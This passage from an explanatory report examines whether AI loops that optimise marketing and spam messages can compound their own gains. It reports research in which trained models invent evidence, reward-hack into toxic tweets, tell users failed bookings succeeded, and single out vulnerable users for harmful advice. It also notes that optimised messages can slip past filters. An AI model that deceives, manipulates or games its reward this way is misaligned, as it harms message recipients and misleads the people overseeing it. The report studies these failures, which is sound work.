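The route also requires spam to earn more than it costs from the start. At the retail price of spam delivery, the Storm pharmacy campaign would have earned back about ten cents per dollar spent. Its operators probably paid much less, and whether they had anything to reinvest depends on their actual costs.

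### Agents that rewrite the pipeline

An agent is a language model that can take actions such as editing code and launching jobs. It could directly improve the loop that optimises the messages by rewriting the software that runs it. The best evidence comes from systems that choose which videos or ads to show. They don't write messages, but they learn from audience behaviour in much the same way.

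*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at YouTube, built on Google's Gemini models. One runs every five minutes to propose code changes to a model that ranks videos, train the changed versions and score them on logged data. The other chooses the most promising versions once a day for live tests on users. Both use a shared journal of past experiments.

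The agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. Individual gains were small, and the best launches on the first part of YouTube where Wang and colleagues used the system raised the site-wide metric by 0.06%. That is respectable for a mature system, and the agents' launches on average outperformed 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months.

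The agents also made the ranking model train eight times faster without hurting its results. This improves the improver itself, since every later experiment needs less training time. But live tests take days or weeks. If training takes eight hours and a live test takes a week, cutting training to one hour shortens the whole cycle by only 4%.

People improved the agents' instructions. Left alone, the agents drifted into tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. Wang and colleagues fixed this by telling the agents to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. People also supplied the initial research ideas and reviewed the final results.

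Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes a similar agent for the models that rank ads. It runs experiments for days or weeks at a time, after engineers approve its plan and computing budget. Three engineers used it to produce proposals for eight models, a job that previously took two engineers per model. Meta notes that improvements have become harder to find as its models have matured, which keeps r down. The agent can speed up its own experiments somewhat by using a tool, described in Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), that optimises the low-level code the models run on.

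*EvoRec* (2026) proposes a recommender that runs without people, in which one agent periodically rewrites the system's library of skills. The library is part of what does the improving, so better skills could speed up later rounds of improvement.

### Lessons carried between campaigns

A loop could also compound its gains by applying what it learned in one campaign to the next. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that does this across many ads-ranking models. It records every result in shared notes, organised by technique and by model, and reads them at the start of each session. Its best results came from reusing techniques that had worked on similar models. It did worse on models that engineers had recently changed, because its ideas fitted the older versions. Notes about a mailing list could similarly go out of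 date as readers tire of a style.

At YouTube, Wang and colleagues moved their agents to another part of the site, with different data and a different model. The method still worked there, although the findings from the first location did not carry over. The agents produced workable proposals within a few rounds, and one launch raised the local metric by 1.10%, more than any launch in the first location.

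This difference affects whether gains compound. Suppose the promoter runs ten newsletters and wants to know whether subject lines with a concrete figure get a tenth more clicks than ones phrased as questions. At a 3% click rate, a test takes about 106,000 recipients. Running it once and sharing the answer could save the other nine newsletters almost a million test emails in total, but that saving happens only once, and the next comparison needs just as many recipients. A note on how to choose better questions to test, or how to predict which drafts are worth testing, could reduce the testing needed in every later round. Among the systems that Liu and colleagues review, MetaSkill-Evolve separates these two kinds of lesson. It updates its skills for the task often, and its guidance on how to analyse results and propose changes less often.

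### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the comparison is that a fully closed loop weakens human control, because no person has to understand why a change worked or approve it. The methods gradually change in pursuit of the same goal. At YouTube, an agent rewrote the ranking model's training reward and added a signal of whether the user was actively engaged, while the company's top-level metrics stayed the same. A person reviewed that change before launch. A promoter who asks only for more opens might review nothing, and after fifty rounds the system could be using tactics that nobody chose.

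Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks will not push a control rod back out of the pile, whereas an AI may find a way around an obstacle. A message loop can get around filters without any plan, because selecting messages for clicks also selects those that get past filters. This can happen even when r is far below 1, so the worry about control doesn't depend on explosive growth.

The comparison is much weaker as a forecast of growth, mainly because the most important component, the language model, is improved outside the loop. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues kept their agent's tools and prompts fixed and tested it with different language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 completed almost all of a set of multistep tasks. Other models couldn't run the loop at all, and often invented job identifiers. At YouTube, the larger of two Gemini models found clearly better settings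 than the smaller one when both explored the same number of ideas. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose from about 145 to 159. A promoter can benefit from such progress by switching to a newer model, but clicks on the newsletter don't contribute to it.

Gao, Sunkara and colleagues attribute their agent's reliability more to its tools and evaluation methods than to the model's reasoning ability. A loop that improved those parts by itself could therefore improve the agent a good deal without changing its base model. Such gains would be local, and the weaker models' results show that they depend on a capable enough base model.

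The promoter's loop, like the compiler, also has a narrow target. Good's argument works because designing machines is one of the things the machine does well. Learning to write better subject lines does not teach a system to design machines, to program or to run better experiments.

### AI research at the leading laboratories

An AI laboratory can use a model that is better at programming to write training code, build tools and run experiments for the next model. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) lists 39 cases, including language models that generated training data or refined prompts.

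AI has since taken on a large share of the work. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's developers used AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, but still checked that code line by line. Anthropic said that fully recursive systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

Zitong Yang, a researcher whom Schlak interviewed shortly before he joined OpenAI, said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He considered verification the main gap, because an AI that can't judge its own results may stall after one round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, put the chance of achieving this at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a commercial interest in the idea but also works on the problem directly.

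Message loops also have a verification problem. In AI research, software can check within minutes whether code runs, but the value of a research idea may take months to become clear. In message loops, clicks arrive within days but are a poor measure of the promoter's real aim. The larger difference is that a better programming model can speed up many parts of the next project, whereas a better subject line mostly brings in more readers.

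Even for the laboratories, it is uncertain whether r exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* frames the question as "foom" or "fizzle", depending on whether an improvement in AI software leads to a proportionally larger or smaller improvement in the research that AI then produces. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree because existing estimates rest on flawed data and models. Explosive growth is therefore unproven even at the laboratories, but they have a feedback path that the message loop lacks.

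### Three observable tests

**Gains per cycle do not shrink.** To test this in a message loop, the promoter has to keep the audience and volume constant, so that growth in traffic isn't mistaken for improvement in the messages. In each cycle, the promoter sends the original message to a random part of the list and the newest one to another, then compares conversions per original subscriber. If successive equal cycles add 10%, 10% and 10%, growth is exponential so far, whereas gains of 10%, 5% and 2% show that it is slowing. A few good cycles are weak evidence that exponential growth will continue, since the early part of an S-curve looks the same.

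Testing whether the updating method itself has improved calls for a direct comparison between an old version and a new one. The promoter could give January's updating software and June's the same base model and the same ten subject lines, then run each on a random half of the mailing list. The better version is the one that raises audience response more from that common start, even if the other has produced better messages so far.

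Researchers have run such comparisons on AI research agents. Liu and colleagues describe one in which a system called MetaRSI-v1 continued from the same starting point with and without an update to its improver. In the second period, it gained 7.2 points with the update and 4.9 without. Over five periods, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The system passed this test because the updated method was better, but it failed the previous one because the gains per period shrank in both versions. Researchers also compared a research agent produced by another system, AIDE², with that system's original improver. After three runs of each, the scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference.

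**Progress continues without new outside models or human fixes.** For this test, the promoter freezes the base model and stops repairing the software, but the system may still edit its own prompts, notes and code. The promoter logs every exception to these rules, even small ones like restarting a failed job or rejecting a bad idea, since each may be what keeps the loop going. The YouTube and Meta systems were not built to run this way, because YouTube's agents depended on people for research ideas and Meta's A-MLE stops for an engineer's approval after every stage. If a message loop levels off under these conditions and improves again only when the promoter installs a newer model, the new gains come from that model's developer.

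## Experiments with simulated audiences

Running such tests on real recipients takes weeks, and if the loop starts producing deceptive messages, those messages will harm real people. Several research groups have therefore used language models to play customers, voters or chatbot users. A simulated audience responds within seconds, so researchers can train a generator on the responses and then check whether its messages have become less honest.

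### Competing for twenty personas

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment close to the promoter's case. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

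GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 personas, each with a short biography. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages about the same product, candidate or article, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two ways of training the generator on these responses. Rejection fine-tuning trains it on the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message, and discards the other message. Text feedback also trains the generator to predict what each of the 20 personas thought of the two messages. Those thoughts may show which parts of a pitch worked, which can't be learned from the personas' choices alone.

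Both methods retrain the generator's weights, but each training run made a single pass through one batch of responses, so the experiment covers one turn of the loop. Each run took only one or two hours on one graphics processor. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

### What the percentages mean

El and Zou measured success by having the trained and untrained versions of a model write about the same item and letting the personas choose between them. The excess win rate is the trained version's share of the choices minus 50 percentage points, so +6.26 means the personas chose it 56.26% of the time. Every simulated customer has to buy one of the two products, so total sales can't change, although the abstract calls the result an increase in sales.

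GPT-4o checked each message for harm by answering yes-or-no questions (probes) about it. The table gives the excess win rates in percentage points and the share of messages each probe flagged. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: excess win rate** | | +0.08 | +0.52 | | +6.26 | +5.93 |
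| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| **Elections: excess win rate** | | +2.41 | +3.04 | | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| **Social media: excess win rate** | | +5.44 | +7.51 | | +2.82 | +2.43 |
| Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
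| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

With text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, a relative increase of 188.6%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular with the personas.

Many of the other changes are small in absolute terms. The abstract's "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran each probe three times, and in two of those runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

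The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. For sales, it pairs Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning (6.3 points) with its harm from text feedback (14.0%). For elections, it pairs Llama's gain from text feedback (4.9 points) with Qwen's harms from rejection fine-tuning (22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism). Only the social media figures all come from one run. El and Zou's abstract listed at the machine-learning conference ICML repeats these pairings.

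Matching the figures properly changes their sizes but not their direction. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points in elections, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. In sales, though, Qwen had the largest relative increase in harm with almost no gain. After rejection fine-tuning, its misrepresentation rose by 57.1% and its excess win rate was 0.08.

The wording of the probes matters too. The disinformation probe flags any number or statistic that is not in the source, so it flags true figures the model remembers from elsewhere and misses invented claims that contain no number. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of "at least 78". Human annotators agreed with the probes on 88 of 100 sampled messages, but 20 messages per probe are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, and several of the measured harms are no larger than that.

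The flagged messages also can't account for most of the gain in win rate. If every additional post with an invented number won all its contests instead of half, Qwen's increase of 3.1 percentage points in such posts would add about 1.6 points to its win rate. The actual gain was 7.5 points. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation explains less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless the probes missed a lot of dishonesty, most of the improvement came from something else, such as style or emphasis. A sender could perhaps filter out the false claims and keep most of the gain.

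El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The generators again became more popular, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and methods, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

### Do people agree with the personas?

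El and Zou recruited 40 people online and showed each of them about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy. Excluding two people who failed attention checks left 925 choices covering 49 products. Of these choices, 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained version, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

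The result is good evidence that this generator had learned something people like and not just a quirk of GPT-4o mini, although the participants didn't spend any money. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because the significance test treated all 925 choices as independent even though each person made many of them and 19 people judged each pair.

The check does not cover elections, social media or Qwen. It also provides very little evidence about deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, the probe would flag only one or two of 49 pitches. El and Zou did not test whether people prefer false pitches or notice that they are false.

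### Why training for persuasion can produce false claims

A stronger test of dishonesty comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and had one model play the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade the juror to convict. Since the list was fixed, a third step could check every claim against it. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief:

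reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × (score for correct format)

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 10% by 49 percentage points, and the larger one raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of their training.

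To find out why, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. The tactics most strongly linked to a larger change in belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind, as well as some legitimate ones such as logical argument. The reward is the same for both kinds, and the optimiser selects whichever is easier to find.

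Some of the invention was unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. A promoter who relies on the generator to check its own facts may therefore get worse checks as training continues. Teaching the models to spot fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed their tactics as prosecutors.

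Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics in the reward worked better, and cut their number by more than half. But with the penalty, the change in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter. Training without it had improved the change by three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger.

Such training doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of a similar online method produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. The amount of training, the task and the juror's gullibility probably all affect the result, and no experiment has yet varied them together.

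### Loops that leave the weights alone

A loop can drift towards harmful messages without any retraining. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in-context reward hacking for this. The model sees the results of its earlier attempts in its prompt and revises its next one to score better, and harmful side effects grow along the way. If R_h measures how well an attempt serves the stated goal and R_s how safe it is, in-context reward hacking has occurred by attempt t when

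R_h(t) > R_h(1) and R_s(t) < R_s(1)

In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic even though nobody had asked for toxicity.

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran the tweet experiment on four models, with GPT-3.5 scoring engagement. Toxicity tended to rise from one revision to the next in 55% of runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. About half the runs would show a rise by chance even if there were no real trend, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak. The measure counts small and large increases equally, so it can't show how toxic the tweets became. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

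With an instruction to put safety above the task, the share of runs with rising toxicity fell to 35% for the Qwen model but only to 70% for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues reduced GPT-4's share to 37% by having it list possible harms before it started, then generating several candidates in each round and selecting for safety as well as engagement. Engagement scores still improved. A promoter might therefore need to check safety in every round, since one line in the original prompt may not be enough.

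In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for contracts in 50 simulated bidding scenarios. After a session, each model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own strategy notes. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised Qwen3-Max's win rate from 12% to 56%, and the model also made more false claims. The experiment is weak evidence that deception emerges from such a loop, because even before any revision, and without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-turn bids. It is better evidence that a loop will refine a dishonest tactic that already seems to work.

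### Manipulating a small minority

A message loop often has data about each recipient, such as past purchases or which emails they opened. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does with such data when only some people are easy to manipulate. They trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each of many rounds of training, the new version held new conversations and received new ratings.

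At first, harmful answers could win over all the simulated users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to return to drugs or violence if they said they wanted to. In another task, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues then changed the simulated therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

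This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. A promoter who reads 50 messages chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that went to the vulnerable 2%. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the targeting either.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

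The researchers set up the simulated vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a loop can learn if such people exist, but not how common they are. Real users' ratings also reward harmful answers to some extent, as OpenAI found with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o (covered in a later section).

Training on bad feedback could also make a model less honest in unrelated tasks. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct act as a therapist for simulated users, some of them "biased" towards unhealthy behaviour. They trained the model on the conversations the users rated highest, then tested it on DeceptionBench, a set of questions for checking whether a model's answers contradict its beliefs.

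| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.9% |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that training with 10% biased users is enough to make the model more dishonest. Against the fair comparison, a model trained with no biased users, the increase is 2.6 percentage points. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so the difference is roughly four answers, and the rate was lower with 20% biased users than with 10%. The increases at 50% and 100% are more convincing. A second training method, which also used the lowest-rated conversations, gave a rate of 31.1% with 10% biased users and only 32.2% with 100%. With 5% biased users, the two methods lowered the score on a separate honesty test by about 3 and 7 points.

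### What a simulated audience leaves out

The personas in El and Zou's experiment read both messages carefully because they were instructed to. Most recipients of spam don't read it carefully, as the Storm pharmacy campaign's tiny visit rate showed. A pitch that wins 56% of comparisons may make no difference to people who delete it after seeing the subject line, and a simulation that makes personas choose between two messages can't detect this.

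The messages also reached every persona, whereas a spam filter might block a real email for the same invented discount or urgent claim that wins a persona over. The personas could not complain to a mail provider or unsubscribe. A real sender who trained on the same choices might no longer be able to reach inboxes, and so would have a reason for restraint that was missing from the simulation.

The simulated readers also don't tire of repetition, because El and Zou's prompts gave each persona a character and two messages, with no memory of earlier ones. A phrase that works once will keep working however often the generator uses it. Real readers may also know that a claim is false, or find out after buying the product. El and Zou accept that real feedback might reduce dishonesty for this reason. Feedback based on clicks might not, because readers click before they buy the product and find out.

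Using one model to judge another is also a problem. El and Zou acknowledge that GPT-4o mini may rate text that resembles its own more highly, and longer training makes over-optimisation for that preference more likely. Their human check is reassuring for a single pass but doesn't extend to fifty. In the Old Bailey experiment, the same model played the juror and audited the prosecutor's tactics, and in Ying and colleagues' bidding contest, GPT-4o chose the winner and counted the lies. Anything the judging model fails to detect therefore affects both the reward and the measurement of harm.

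Simulated people also differ from the people they imitate, and the direction of the difference varies. The agents in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) wrote in too neutral a style, and their patterns of interaction and toxicity did not correlate significantly with real data. This may be partly because the simulation covered only 21 days. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), by contrast, models shown a real user's posts mostly wrote replies more toxic than that user's typical post. Tests on a simulated audience could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well an aggressive message works.

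Real responses have quirks that a designer is unlikely to think of simulating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions. People tend to give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye in every turn.

A simulated audience would be close to the real one if the real buyers were also AI models. El and Zou point out that shoppers may come to rely on AI assistants that read product descriptions and buy on their behalf. A seller could then train against a copy of the same assistant, and the quirks in how one model judges another's text would affect real purchases.

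## Randomised tests on users of commercial platforms

Real users skim, get bored and ignore messages, so their clicks are better evidence than a simulated audience's choices. Meta, Nextdoor and Baidu have tested four systems that use past audience responses to improve generated text. In each test, the company randomly assigned users, advertisers or page views to the new system or an alternative. Company employees wrote or co-wrote all the reports of these tests, and a company has less reason to publish a test that failed.

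### Generated subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor's tests from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but unlike the later tests, they compared people's own wording with text generated both with and without user feedback. The control group received emails whose subject line was the opening words of a neighbour's post. Zeng and colleagues counted how often people in each group then visited the site or app.

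| Source of the subject line | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts an interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
| The same, but only if the reward model prefers it to the opening words | +1% |

The last version also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%, though Zeng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains.

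One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", is more informative but looks like marketing, and it got 56% as many clicks as the original.

The reward model helped mainly by keeping most of ChatGPT's lines out of the emails. It approved only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that users preferred. Of all the ChatGPT lines it approved, 67% were winners. Its overall accuracy of 67% was only a modest improvement on always keeping the opening words, which would have been right about 60% of the time because they had won 60% of the training pairs.

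Picking the best of five ChatGPT drafts gave a predicted score 42% higher than a single draft, but in a live test it showed no clear advantage over choosing between one ChatGPT line and the opening words. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the way they ran the test added noise. Another possible explanation is over-optimisation of the predicted score.

Nextdoor also tried generated text in phone notifications. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes three styles of summary that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt. Notifications with these summaries had open rates that were 94%, 93% and 86% of the rate for notifications with the users' own words.

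### AdLlama: one round of training on past clicks

Meta's AdLlama went further than Nextdoor's system by retraining the generator. Jiang and colleagues started with ads for which advertisers had written several texts. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, and paired those that had run with the same image, title and target audience. This gave about 7 million pairs, and in each they counted the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner.

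The reward model trained on these pairs picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. The task is hard partly because the recorded winner is often the worse ad. If two ads have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and get 2,000 views each, the better one will get more clicks only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge couldn't beat 71% on such pairs.

Next, Jiang and colleagues trained the generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, against this reward model. The penalties for drift and length described earlier did not prevent over-optimisation. Training could reliably raise the predicted score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose which saved version of the generator to use.

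From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or an older model that imitated curated rewrites of ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for their earlier click rates, budgets and industries, the click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the older model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% calculated from the standard error.

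Without the adjustment, the click rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%. These rates give the most weight to advertisers with the most views, so a few large advertisers with unusual click rates can shift them. The adjusted figure is more reliable because it takes each advertiser's history into account.

Part of the gain may have come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama made about the same number of ads but more variations of them, 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so a larger choice could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Advertisers also chose which texts ran, so they could reject bad suggestions before any user saw them. Only about 26% of the advertisers had made an ad with the tool in the months before the test, so the average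 over all advertisers may understate the effect on those who used it.

AdLlama did not learn during the ten-week test, so the result covers only one round of offline training. A second round would have to train on clicks on AdLlama's own texts, and its gain could be larger, smaller or negative. Because the test compared AdLlama with an older model, it also does not show whether AdLlama's texts perform better than human-written ones.

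### Fifty versions of one email

Meta's later system leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues trained a small ranking model, the critic, on the advertiser's past experiments. After the critic ranks the first drafts, the generator writes an explanation of how the top drafts differ from the bottom ones and uses it to write more. The system runs this process several times in parallel and sends the highest-ranked draft from each run to human reviewers.

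The main test compared 40 versions produced this way with 10 human-written versions of a promotional email. The email went to 5.1 million people in three batches. The first batch was split equally among the versions, and the other two were split using Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues also ran two smaller tests.

| Test | AI versions | Human versions | Recipients | Lead of best AI version over best human one |
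|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 40 | 10 | 5.1 million | 45.1% |
| Phone notification | 10 | 3 | 2.7 million | 46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 25 | 7 | 2.1 million | 36.2% |

In the main test, the AI versions' lead was in open rate. The comparison favours AI because it supplied 40 of the 50 versions, so an AI version would have come first 80% of the time even if all 50 had been drawn from the same bell curve. AI versions took the top six places, which would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

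But the extra chances can't easily explain a lead of 45%. Lee and colleagues' figures for a simulation based on this test imply that the best human version was only about 2% above the human average. Unless a few very bad versions lowered that average, the human open rates were close together, and 30 more human versions would probably not have included one 45% better than the rest.

The AI versions varied more than the human ones. At most 20 of the 40 beat the average human version, and only six beat the best one. The benefit came from finding the few exceptional AI versions rather than picking one at random.

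The critic was bad at identifying the six AI versions that beat the best human version. None of them were in its top ten, and it ranked the eventual winner 19th. The version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human version. Its top 30 did include five of the six, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the critic is useful for drawing up a shortlist. The evidence for this is weak, since 30 versions picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The critic may have helped earlier by steering the rewrites and removing weak drafts, but the test can't show this because it included no unrefined AI versions for comparison.

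The live test was therefore essential, but it could have been much smaller. In the simulation, about 10,000 recipients in total were enough to find, with high probability, a version that beat the best human one. Splitting traffic equally worked about as well as Thompson sampling, which mainly reduced the number of people who got a weak version. Detecting the rise in click rate from 3.0% to 3.3% in the earlier example needed 53,000 recipients per version. The simulation needed fewer because opens are more common than clicks and a 45% gap is much easier to detect than a 10% one.

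A promoter with a modest list could therefore find an exceptional subject line if the generator had written one. But the promoter might lack the past experiments needed to train a critic, and Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for smaller advertisers. They also do not report sales figures. A misleading subject line could raise opens without selling anything, so the 45% does not show a gain in revenue.

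### Repeated rounds and fresh responses

The system rewrites its drafts only once because further rounds made them worse. To test the effect of further rounds, Lee and colleagues trained two critics on separate sets of past experiments. The first guided the rewriting, and the second only scored the results. No new users saw these drafts, so the second critic's scores were a substitute for user responses.

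| Gain according to | After one round of rewriting | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out critic | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |
| Guiding critic | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |

The gains are differences in Bradley-Terry score from the first drafts. By the formula given earlier, a gain of 0.355 means that a rewritten draft beats a first draft about 59% of the time, and a gain of 0.160 means about 54%. Over-optimisation appeared as early as the second round, when the guiding critic's score rose slightly while the held-out score fell by more than a third. By the third round, the guiding critic's score had also fallen.

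A fixed critic makes the same errors in every round, because more rounds add no information about readers. Suppose it overrates the word "today" because a few successful emails happened to contain it. The first rewrite adds "today" along with some real improvements. Later rewrites have fewer real improvements to make, so more of the apparent gain comes from the error.

Fresh responses can correct the error. If the promoter sends the drafts with "today" and readers ignore them, a critic retrained on those results will stop scoring drafts higher for containing the word. The new data also cover the kind of text the generator now writes, which was rare or absent in the old critic's training data.

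Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this remedy in a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small generator against a small reward model and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. After each round, the large model compared pairs of the generator's latest answers, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new small reward model on those comparisons.

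Heavy optimisation against the first reward model drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even when the generator had moved just as far from its starting point. But gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

The results depended on what carried over between rounds. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the generator from its original version. When the generator instead continued from its latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, even with a new reward model. A promoter who collects fresh responses may therefore still need to undo earlier changes to the generator. The simulated judges' tastes also never changed, unlike those of people on a mailing list.

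In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Alibaba tested a generator's product titles against human-written ones on shoppers, then trained the generator on the results. The first attempt used 50,000 pairs and failed, as the retrained generator's titles won only 42.1% of comparisons with human-written ones.

The main problem was noise. A model trained on products with no more than 100 page views picked the better title in only 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500. The developers then gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in click rate and to pairs that ranked the same way in a duplicate test. They also had the generator imitate different successful titles to make its drafts more varied. The resulting system raised click-through rate by 1.11% over human-written titles, and revenue per thousand views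 by 1.02%. This suggests that fresh responses can improve a generator if each text receives enough of them.

### Interactor: a reward for accuracy as well as clicks

Baidu's Interactor writes the descriptions that appear under the titles of search ads. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, trained its generator by reinforcement learning with three components in the reward:

reward = knowledge check + 2 × accuracy check + 5 × predicted click rate

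A language model performs the two checks and scores each 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A description passes the knowledge check if it includes general information relevant to the user's search. It passes the accuracy check if the advertiser's web page supports every specific claim and brand name.

The weights penalise false claims heavily. A message that fails the accuracy check loses 2 points, as much as it would lose if its predicted click rate fell by 40 percentage points. Since the average predicted rate is about 12%, an invented discount is very unlikely to raise clicks enough to offset the penalty if the check catches it. The sales pitches trained on simulated customers had no such penalty.

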